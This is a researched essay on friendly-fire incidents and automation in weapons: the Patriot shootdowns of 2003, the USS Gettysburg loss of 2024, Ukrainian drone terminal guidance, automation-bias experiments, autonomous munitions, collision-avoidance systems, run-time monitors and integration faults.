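A missing IFF reply is weaker evidence that an object is hostile when more friendly aircraft are flying. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, against nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose IFF had failed on 2 per cent of those flights. Then 820 friendly flights and nine missiles would have sent no reply, so only about 1 per cent of the silent objects would have been hostile. If 1 in 100 of the silent friendly flights also resembled a missile at some point, crews would have seen about eight friendly aircraft that looked like missiles and sent no reply, nearly as many as the real missiles. Both percentages are invented, but the board made the same argument. It noted that with 60 Patriot batteries deployed,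 crews may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

Armed forces can reduce the risk of hitting friendly aircraft by keeping their fighters and missile batteries in separate areas. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, written for the US Congress soon after the 1991 Gulf War, lists operating both in the same area as a case where fear of hitting friendly forces is the main limit on tactics. Better identification could lift that limit, but fighters and missile batteries would then operate together more often, giving the remaining errors more chances to cause harm.

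### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army introduced Patriot in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In the 2003 Iraq war, the upgraded Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

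In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the 2003 Iraq war. Two of these, or 18 per cent, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot was not assigned to defend against aircraft, but crews could fire at ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, at anti-radiation missiles. The restriction therefore did not protect a jet once the software had classified it as a missile.

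The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF query and received no answer. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at a height of about 5.5 kilometres.

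The classification software worked as programmed. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that it classified a Tornado coming in to land as a missile. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have, although narrower criteria might have missed an Iraqi missile that nobody knew about.

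The jet would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the board expected the software to reclassify it when its flight path changed. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley gives less than 10 seconds, perhaps because he counts from a later moment. Even with a full minute, a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar has a strong reason not to wait.

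The Tornado's IFF may have been silent for the whole mission. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times, but the cockpit did not display certain power failures. The board considered a power failure the most likely explanation. The air force had a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew unaware of the failure would not have known to use it. American investigators also blamed the transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

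The Patriot battery also had an IFF problem because nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, which the British board counted as a contributory factor. But Mode 1 was a weaker backup than it seems, because the Tornado could not have replied in that mode if the power failure disabled the whole transponder.

The crew also could not easily ask anyone else, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew to recognise the Tornado as friendly without working IFF. The Defense Science Board saw the same weakness across the force. The links between Patriot batteries, AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships were inadequate, as was the matching of their tracks, and a battery could be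 "very much alone". Planners tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged and matched tracks.

On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado loss, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the published summary took more than 20 months to appear and did not explain the misidentification. The agreement between the batteries is less reassuring than it would normally be because both were Patriots and may have made the same mistake for the same reason, like the identical computers on Ariane 5.

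### Why the crews trusted the software

Patriot ran in a largely automatic mode, and its crews had learned to trust it. The Defense Science Board considered this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

Hawley traces the crews' trust to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft. Later upgrades did not fully correct this, and operators' training did not cover it. Testers assumed that operators would compensate for the software's mistakes but never checked whether they could. Automation had changed the job from controlling the weapon by hand to supervising a machine, but the Army still trained crews mainly through repeated drills. It also tended to give key posts to inexperienced soldiers.

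Hawley therefore puts little of the blame on the soldiers who fired. They reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do. The British board also found that training had focused on recognising generic threats, with too little attention to false alarms. Hawley's account fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18, because the crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules, while investigators found violations in the F/A-18 case.

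### Changes to Patriot and their test

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control over each battery. Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In Britain, the head of Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. These changes would have addressed the Tornado's problem, because its crew could have used the existing procedure if they had known about the fault.

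The US Army developed new Patriot software and tested it with a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters. The aim was to move the decision to fire from two soldiers in a van at the battery to a larger team with a better view of the airspace. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, found that dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks, lost network connections and mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still far too common. Army evaluators also concluded that the new version demanded more of its operators than the training standard provided for.

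The new centre therefore depended on the functions that had been weakest in the war. A battalion team can correct a battery's mistake if it sees the right identity on the right track. If the network mismatches the tracks, the team sees a more complete picture with the same error, and the battery has less reason to question an order from above. Hawley's account ends in 2007, so it doesn't show how well later versions perform.

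### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was far better connected than the Patriot battery of 2003. Its Aegis combat system combined the ship's own radar with information from other ships and aircraft, and the cruiser directed air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's group. Early on 22 December 2024, it fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. The first missile hit a jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

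The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of its technical findings. The table combines that account with the timeline in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and a report by Business Insider.

| Equipment | Problem | Known before the shooting? |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16, a radio network for sharing tracks and positions | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening | Yes |
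| The cruiser's IFF | Intermittent faults, including outdated replies on screen, missing encrypted replies and replies not matched to the group's shared radar picture | Yes, but not to the operators on watch |
| The cruiser's core system for exchanging tracks, identities and weapon assignments | "Significant degradation" | Yes, from early in the deployment |
| The cruiser's main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shooting | Yes, it was a routine restriction |
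| Radar on the E-2D aircraft overhead | Trouble that night | Unclear |

Several sources of information were therefore unreliable on the same night. According to Air Force Times' timeline, Link 16 had come back more than two hours before the shooting, so a complete loss of the network does not explain the mistake. An intermittent fault may be more dangerous than an outage here, because operators would notice a blank screen but have little reason to doubt one that shows most friendly aircraft correctly.

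A new shift took over in the cruiser's combat information center as the jets were returning. These operators did not know about the IFF malfunction and saw the jets as unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Houthis in Yemen had just fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the group, so an unknown object heading for the carrier could plausibly have been a missile.

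Others in the strike group had better information. As the cruiser was firing, the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the cruiser had reported as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the staff's watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they also criticised people up and down the chain of command, in part for relying too much on the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that operators across the group had enough information and time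 to prevent the loss. The cruiser had operated with the rest of the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

The investigation lists the faulty IFF and the faulty position reports over Link 16 among the circumstances of the captain's decision. The Navy's press statement, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), omits the equipment faults and attributes the loss to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion. According to TWZ, one Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other surface ships, and another put the cost of correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shooting at over $55 million.

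The human and technical causes are hard to separate, because the main human error was trusting equipment that others knew was faulty. Information about the failures had not been passed properly up the chain of command or across the shift change. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted partial responsibility and wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and proficiency.

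### Networks as remedy and cause

The Tornado shootdown is the strongest argument for networking. A fully connected battery could have seen that the object had been flying at a jet's speed for many minutes, along a route and at a height that returning coalition aircraft used, which an anti-radiation missile does not do. This track history would have been available even with a failed transponder, because it does not depend on IFF. The network would still have needed to match tracks correctly, which the Defense Science Board did not think it could do reliably in 2003.

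There is too little published evidence to tell whether sharing tracks would have helped in the F/A-18 case. A link to a Navy radar that had followed the jet might have corrected the misidentification, but a link between the two Patriot batteries might have reinforced it if one crew took the other's error as independent confirmation.

The Gettysburg already had the connections that the Patriot battery lacked, but faults in those connections helped to cause the loss. When a network works well, operators learn that friendly aircraft are labelled as friendly, so they start to treat a missing label as a sign of an enemy. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft return for every missile fired, and a working network leaves 1 per cent of those aircraft unlabelled. Then about 83 per cent of unlabelled objects are missiles. If faults raise the unlabelled share of aircraft to 20 per cent, there are four unlabelled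 friendly aircraft for every missile, and only 20 per cent of unlabelled objects are missiles. The symbol on the screen looks the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the network's condition can tell which case applies.

The ship still needed information from others, because its own radar had reduced coverage shortly before the shooting, and at least one person elsewhere in the group could see friendly symbols on a supposed missile. A network that was working properly would probably have prevented the loss. These cases most clearly support showing operators the condition of the network along with its tracks. For example, the display could warn them when friendly aircraft with known working transponders stop producing replies. The British check after take-off works on the same principle, since it tests the whole exchange between aircraft and controller instead of the position of a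 switch.

After such a warning, the crew would still have to decide whether to fire. If they hold fire on every unlabelled object while IFF is unreliable, they may let a real missile through. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) lists operators' distrust of such software as a risk, along with faults in the software itself. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second takes 80 seconds to cover 20 kilometres, which is enough time for the crew to ask the carrier whether all its jets have landed, if they know they have a reason to ask.

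## Moving decisions from the operator to the weapon

The Gettysburg's crew could have radioed the carrier before firing, but a drone inside a jamming zone can't contact its operator. This is one reason armies have begun to move decisions from the operator to the weapon. The example munition could go through four stages. In the first, an operator steers it by hand. In the second, it homes in on a target the operator has marked. In the third, it proposes targets for approval, and in the fourth, it chooses targets itself. Each change removes some failures, but it also removes or weakens a check by a person.

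### Steering by hand

The most common attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by hand while watching the drone's video through goggles. The pilot sees the target almost until impact and can turn the drone away if a civilian comes near. This is the last full check on the strike, and it is available only while the radio link holds.

Operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* said that missions with small, cheap, hand-flown FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, though highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Portable jammers protect valuable targets within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the radio link between operator and drone tends to fail in the last seconds of the flight. Hills and the curve of the Earth also block it. Even a working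 link can delay the signal by two or three seconds, in which time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

An army can avoid jamming and still keep the pilot's check by using drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without a radio signal. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones now make up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. However, the cable can snag or break, and the drone still depends on the pilot's skill.

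### Homing on a marked target

At the next stage, the pilot still finds and marks the target, but software flies the final approach. *In Ukraine, a New Arsenal of Killer A.I. Drones Is Being Born* (Chivers, 2025) describes an attack on a warehouse that a Russian drone team was thought to be using. Jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones flown by another pilot. A new pilot then used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and locked it on to the building from high above. The drone lost its link on the way down but still hit an outside wall. It was unclear whether it harmed anyone inside.

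Most such guidance comes as a small module that soldiers or manufacturers add to an existing drone. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) lists terminal guidance and homing among the narrow tasks that drones can do with simple machine-learning models, because these tasks need little processing power. The table gives published claims for four modules. CSIS collected the claims for VGI-9 and ZIR and the price of TFL-1, and Chivers collected the claims for Underdog. RBC-Ukraine reported the trial result for TFL-1, citing Le Monde. Most of the figures come from the makers, and none comes from an independent test.

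| Module | Claims |
|---|---|
| VGI-9 | Hits targets moving at up to 80 km/h |
| ZIR | Locks on from 1 km, flies by itself for up to 3 km, accurate to about 90 cm |
| TFL-1 | Guides the last 400–500 m, costs $50–100, hit with all of its first 10 test launches |
| Underdog | Guides the last 400 m in early versions and 2,000 m by summer 2025; makers delivered over 50,000 in that year |

TFL-1's ten hits in ten attempts are encouraging, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its hit rate precisely. A module that hits three times out of four would hit all ten in about one such test in eighteen.

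A module of this kind usually stores a small picture of the marked object. In each video frame, it predicts where the object should be, compares the image around that point with the stored picture, and steers towards the best match. Because the object looks larger and its angle can change as the drone approaches, the software keeps updating the picture. In The Fourth Law's TFL-1, one algorithm follows the target's movement, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

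The updates are also a weakness. If each new picture includes a little of the hedge beside the truck, the stored picture can gradually turn into a picture of the hedge. Smoke, glare or a tree may also hide the target, and if a similar truck comes out from behind the tree first, the module may match that one instead. Designers can set a minimum similarity below which the module stops tracking. Raising the minimum makes the module less likely to accept other vehicles but more likely to lose a real target that has merely turned a corner.

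Confusion is more likely at long range because the software has fewer pixels to compare. On a camera with 640 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, a tank seven metres long covers about 43 pixels at 100 metres, 11 at 400 metres and 2 at two kilometres. Locking on at two kilometres requires a higher-resolution camera or a narrower field of view.

Chivers watched an Underdog module chase a car in a field for half an hour, and the driver could not shake it off. But the car was alone, in daylight, moving slowly and always in view, with no branches or power lines in the way. The module follows whatever the pilot marks, and when the pilot's cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, it gave the option to lock on to that too. There appear to be no published figures on how often drones in combat lose a marked target or switch to another object.

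Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS that guided drones succeed 70 to 80 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent, a crew needs 1.3 drones per hit on average, compared with 8 for hand-flown drones at 12.5 per cent. This fits CSIS's estimate that one or two drones can now achieve what used to take eight or nine. Guided drones succeed only about twice as often as drones flown by skilled pilots.

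These rates are estimates from interviews, and it is unclear whether the rates for both groups include every drone that took off. A strike within a "reasonable radius" also counts as a success, so the drone will probably hit the tank but may miss its weak spot. Ukrainian technicians told Chivers that such weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. That is compatible with the estimates if skilled pilots aim better while the link lasts and guided drones do better once it fails. Performance also depends on battlefield conditions, according to people in the industry cited in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*.

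Terminal guidance prevents failures caused by a lost link, delayed video or unsteady piloting, but if the link is lost, the pilot can't check the target again before impact. At 30 metres per second, a drone covers the last 400 metres in 13 seconds, during which a pedestrian can walk about 19 metres. Over 2,000 metres, the flight takes 67 seconds and the pedestrian can walk more than 90 metres. Locking on at 2,000 metres instead of 400 therefore helps against jamming, but the scene has five times as long to change after the pilot's decision. If the link holds, the pilot can still break off the attack, as Underdog's test pilot did each time before impact.

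The modules also change who makes the decision. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day. An army gains many more operators, but a soldier with a day's training has seen far fewer vehicles through a drone's camera than a pilot with months of practice.

### Proposing targets

At the third stage, software searches the video and marks possible targets for the operator to approve. *They evolve* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) describes an early example, a drone that outlined people in green and turned the chosen outline red once the pilot locked on. ZIR's software sorts what it finds into classes such as infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars. According to CSIS, the average recognition range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre.

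Software that marks possible targets on the operator's screen speeds up the search and reduces the number of targets that a tired operator overlooks. The operator still decides, but starts from a picture the software has already marked. If the software has drawn a box labelled "tank" around a tractor, the operator has to find a reason to disagree with it. If it has not marked a real tank, the operator may never look at that part of the screen.

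Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It produces errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came. The usual military example is the Patriot crews of 2003. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the example of the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it.

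*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Michael Horowitz is the former official who updated the Pentagon's directive. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an algorithm, described either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

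People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge encourages overconfidence in the machine. People also switched more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well in practice.

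However, switching is not always an error. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice described as well tested. The experiment measures how readily people rely on advice, but it is weaker evidence of how often a competent operator would accept a bad target.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers about 60 per cent as often as the civilians. The rates were 14 and 23 per cent in the paper's summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its comparison of conditions. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while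 the difference for civilians was negligible. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the civilians followed wrong advice from the algorithm 9 per cent of the time.

The study presents this as some evidence that military education helps, but notes that it cannot prove the cause. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets had better reason to keep their own answers, since they got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right and the civilians got 52 per cent. The groups also took the test three years apart. Neither group was tested while tired, under fire or after approving dozens of targets that day.

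A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the software be right 200 times in a row has little practice catching its mistakes. Advice that is hard to understand also causes problems. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) analyses an imaginary air traffic system whose recommendations controllers cannot understand in time. Some controllers would start to ignore its advice, and others would accept it without understanding it.

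Faster software can also leave people more to approve. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in a US Army corps used the Maven system to match a targeting cell that had needed over two thousand support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those two thousand collected and sorted data, which software can do well. But each remaining person handles a far larger share of the targets, and so either has less time for each one or becomes the slowest part of the process. If people become the slowest part, commanders will be tempted to do without them.

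### Choosing targets

A munition that chooses its own targets needs no data link to an operator, and nobody has to find the target before launch. The operator decides only whether the munition may attack anything in the search area that fits the software's criteria, and no longer judges individual targets. The Pentagon classifies such a munition as an autonomous weapon, which can trigger a separate review.

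A few weapons in the war in Ukraine come close to this. The Ukrainian company X-Drone told Chivers that it had trained drones to look for a stationary target, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* reports that analysts who examined crashed Russian V2U drones concluded that the drones can fly for up to an hour and strike without human intervention. CSIS describes the V2U as fully autonomous but says nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish. Wreckage can show what a drone is equipped to do, but not how often it attacks without a person's approval or what it hits.

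The former Pentagon official Paul Scharre set out the main safety argument against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He accepts that they may fail less often than people do, but he is concerned about how much damage a failing weapon can do before anyone stops it. He calls this the weapon's damage potential, and it depends on the warhead, the number of shots, the area the weapon can reach and the time until a person can intervene.

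He compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and a crew fires it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would be far more likely to find one, and its crew might be unable to call it back. A Harpy can hit only one wrong target, but a reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out.

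Scharre also points out that identical software makes the same mistake everywhere, whereas different people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes. In his peacetime example, eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific, and all their onboard computers shut down because of a fault that testing had not revealed. He warns that a similar fault in target selection could cause a whole fleet of weapons to attack friendly forces at once.

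A made-up example shows what this adds to the ordinary risk of error. On one day in 50, wet roads and a low sun make the munition's software classify tractors as rocket launchers. On other days it makes no mistakes. An army that launches munitions one at a time and checks each strike will hit one tractor on the bad day and then stop, while an army that launches 100 together, without links, may hit 100. The fault rate is 2 per cent in both cases, but the first army makes an average of 0.02 wrong strikes per day and the second makes 2.

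If the 100 munitions instead ran different software with unrelated faults, each affecting 2 per cent of attacks, they would also average 2 wrong strikes a day. But these would be spread fairly evenly, and the army would soon notice them. With identical software, the wrong strikes all come on one day in 50, so a ten-day trial would have about an 82 per cent chance of recording none. An enemy who discovered the cause could also trigger the fault whenever it chose.

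### Human error and hard limits

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that people also make terrible mistakes, and the losses of 2003 and 2024 support this. A pilot flying with a two-second video delay near a jammer sets a poor standard of safety. Scharre concedes that a supervising operator may notice a fault only after the first wrong strike. His claim that people err in different ways also has exceptions, because soldiers with the same training and screen can make the same mistake, as when two Patriot batteries misidentified the same Navy jet.

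The stronger part of the reply is that an army can limit the damage in advance. Wrong strikes cannot outnumber the shots fired or, if each weapon picks a different object, the objects in the search area that look like targets. If the countryside has one tractor for every two square kilometres, 100 munitions searching 100 square kilometres could hit 50 tractors, while 100 restricted to 4 square kilometres could hit 2. Launching the munitions in five waves of 20, and checking the results between waves, would cap the damage at 20 even in the larger area. Scharre himself regards very simple autonomous weapons as manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled conditions.

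Launching in waves gives the enemy time to hide, and a small search area requires someone to know roughly where the targets are, which the autonomous version was partly meant to make unnecessary. The area limit also fails if the munition miscalculates its own position, whereas the crew on the ground can enforce a limit on the number of launches.

Defensive guns and missiles have fired by themselves for decades. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), an analyst on the US Joint Staff, says their record shows a need for safeguards against civilian casualties, friendly fire and premature use of force. Most of these weapons defend a small area for a short time with a crew nearby, advantages that a munition searching a valley for an hour on its own does not have.

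### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which prevents crashes, has the best record of any component that takes a decision away from a person. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to the F-16 in 2014, and the F-35 received it a few years later.

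The system compares the jet's position with a stored map of terrain heights. Several times a second, it calculates the path the jet would follow if the autopilot rolled it upright and pulled up hard. It takes control only when that path is about to come within a set distance of the ground. It then flies the recovery and hands the jet back to the pilot.

A rough formula for the height lost in pulling out of a dive is

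height lost = v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

where v is the speed, γ the angle of the dive, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the number of g the jet pulls. At 250 metres per second, in a 45-degree dive and with a 5 g pull, the jet loses about 470 metres. If it needs a second to roll upright first, it loses another 180. The system would therefore act at about 650 metres plus its margin, less than four seconds before impact.

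It waits until almost the last moment so that it seldom acts while a pilot is still in control of the situation. Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots dive towards the ground on purpose, for example to fire a gun, and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The pilot can also override it.

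By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In one cockpit recording, a student pilot passes out in a hard turn and his F-16 dives at full power until the system pulls it up, while his instructor shouts over the radio for him to recover. A few of the pilots might have recovered in time without the system. But an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed, so the evidence for this system's benefit is much stronger than for most added components.

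Auto GCAS does not protect against other aircraft, and its map may lack a new mast or power line. It cannot save a jet that has too little speed or control left to pull up, and an error in the jet's estimated position would make it compare the jet's path with the wrong terrain. Its task is also easier than that of a weapon that selects targets, because the height of the ground is known in advance and an unnecessary activation usually causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing.

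### Run-time monitors for trained controllers

Engineers want to use the same idea to make neural networks safer. A trained controller may fly a drone better than conventional software does, but nobody can check its response to every possible situation. A run-time monitor is a simpler component that engineers can check separately, and it overrides the controller when a safety limit is about to be crossed. It works in a short cycle:

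1. The trained controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the drone will be if it follows that command.
3. If a simple backup controller could still keep the drone within its limits from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over until the drone has a safe margin again.

The monitor's check does not depend on why the neural network proposed a command. Suppose the example munition must stay out of a zone around a hospital. It flies at 50 metres per second and can turn with a radius of about 255 metres. Half a second of delay adds 25 metres to the distance it needs, and a position error of 30 metres adds another 30. If the backup starts its turn at least 310 metres from the boundary, the munition will stay out regardless of the network's commands.

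The guarantee depends on the accuracy of these figures. If a false map match put the munition's estimated position two kilometres off, as in the earlier example, a monitor using that estimate would let the munition fly over the hospital. An independent position source would help, but on a small munition the monitor will often have to share sensors, battery and processor with the controller it checks. The monitor also needs a safe fallback action. A fighter can climb, but a munition with an empty battery and a live warhead needs a way to disarm itself or a stretch of empty ground to dive into.

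Monitors are well suited to enforcing rules based on a few measurable quantities, such as height, distance to a boundary, time since launch or number of shots. They could enforce most of the limits that make an autonomous weapon's errors bearable. They are less suited to checking whether a vehicle is a tank or a tractor, because a monitor would need its own recognition model, which could have the same gaps in training as the weapon's model.

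## How a new component or software update breaks what worked

A run-time monitor, a new camera or a larger recognition model added to a working weapon needs processor time, power and data that other parts were using. The weapon can then fail even when the new part passes its own tests and the old parts have worked well for years. Engineers call this an integration fault, and it happens because each part depends on unwritten assumptions about the others.

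### How sound parts fail together

Many integration faults arise when two components interpret the same number differently. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program gave the thrusters' effect in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds, a unit about four and a half times smaller. Heights can be confused in the same way. Satellite positioning gives height above an idealised smooth Earth, while most maps give height above sea level, and in parts of Europe the two differ by about 40 metres. If flight software there treats a satellite height as a map height, the munition will calculate that it is 40 metres higher than it is, and will crash if it was meant to fly 30 metres above the ground.

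Time stamps can disagree too. Suppose the example munition's daylight camera stamps each picture when the shutter opens, but the new thermal camera stamps its pictures a tenth of a second later, when they leave its processor. Two pictures with the same time stamp then show the scene a tenth of a second apart, so they fail to line up whenever the munition turns. Trials in straight flight would not reveal the fault.

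A new recognition model can slow down other software that shares its processor. If the camera delivers 30 pictures a second, the processor has 33 milliseconds for each. If tracking takes 20 milliseconds and the new model takes 25, each picture takes 45, so the processor finishes about 22 pictures a second and the rest wait in a queue. After ten seconds it is working on a picture 2.6 seconds old, and a truck driving at 54 kilometres per hour has moved 39 metres since it was taken. Software that discards old pictures avoids the queue, but the tracker then gets fewer pictures and loses more targets. The new model may also take longer over some scenes than others. If it takes only 10 milliseconds over empty fields and 25 over a town, trials on an empty test range won't reveal the delay.

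Delay also makes steering less stable. Guidance software repeatedly measures the error in a munition's heading and moves the fins to correct it. If the correction comes late, the fins keep turning the nose after it has swung past the target. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that a control loop can absorb before its corrections make the swings bigger. For a loop that works at 5 radians per second with a margin of 45 degrees (0.79 radians), the limit is 0.79 / 5, or about 0.16 seconds. An upgrade that adds 0.1 seconds is tolerable alone, but two such upgrades add 0.2 seconds and make the munition swing wider and wider.

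Every added component uses power and gives off heat. If a munition's motor draws 300 watts from a battery that lasts 30 minutes, another 30 watts for cameras and processing cuts the flight to about 27 minutes. Planning software still set for 30 minutes can send the munition to places it cannot reach. Heat affects navigation because the small offsets in accelerometer and gyroscope readings change with temperature, so a hot new processor beside these sensors can make their factory corrections wrong.

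Panter and Falcone (2022) point out in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* that on an uncrewed ship, computers monitor the generators and cooling pumps that keep those same computers running. A sailor can notice a clogged seawater intake and clean it. If nobody is aboard to do this, the cooling weakens, the computers overheat, and the ship can no longer detect its next fault. After a power interruption, the radio link's encryption keys may also need reloading, just when people ashore need the link to find out what is wrong.

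A more accurate component can make a weapon worse if a later part was tuned to the old component's mistakes. Suppose the old recognition model raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of pictures of harmless objects, at random. The tracker's designers therefore required five detections in a row, which random errors produce in only about one of every 3 million sets of five pictures. The new model mislabels only 2 per cent of harmless objects, but it does so consistently. If it labels a certain tractor as a tank, it does so in every picture, and the tractor passes the tracker's test. The model's error rate has fallen by more than half, but the weapon now confirms 2 per cent of harmless objects as targets instead of almost none.

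### Normal accidents and their critics

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known general account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts interact in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads faster than anyone can step in. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are built into the system, even if they are rare. He also thought that safety devices often make things worse, because they add new parts and new interactions.

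The example munition began with a camera, a satellite receiver and a radio link, which makes three pairs of parts that could interfere with each other. Adding the thermal camera, visual navigation and recognition model raised that to six parts and 15 pairs. Most of these pairs will never cause trouble, so the count shows how much there is to check, not how dangerous the munition is. The munition is also tightly coupled, especially in the last seconds of a dive.

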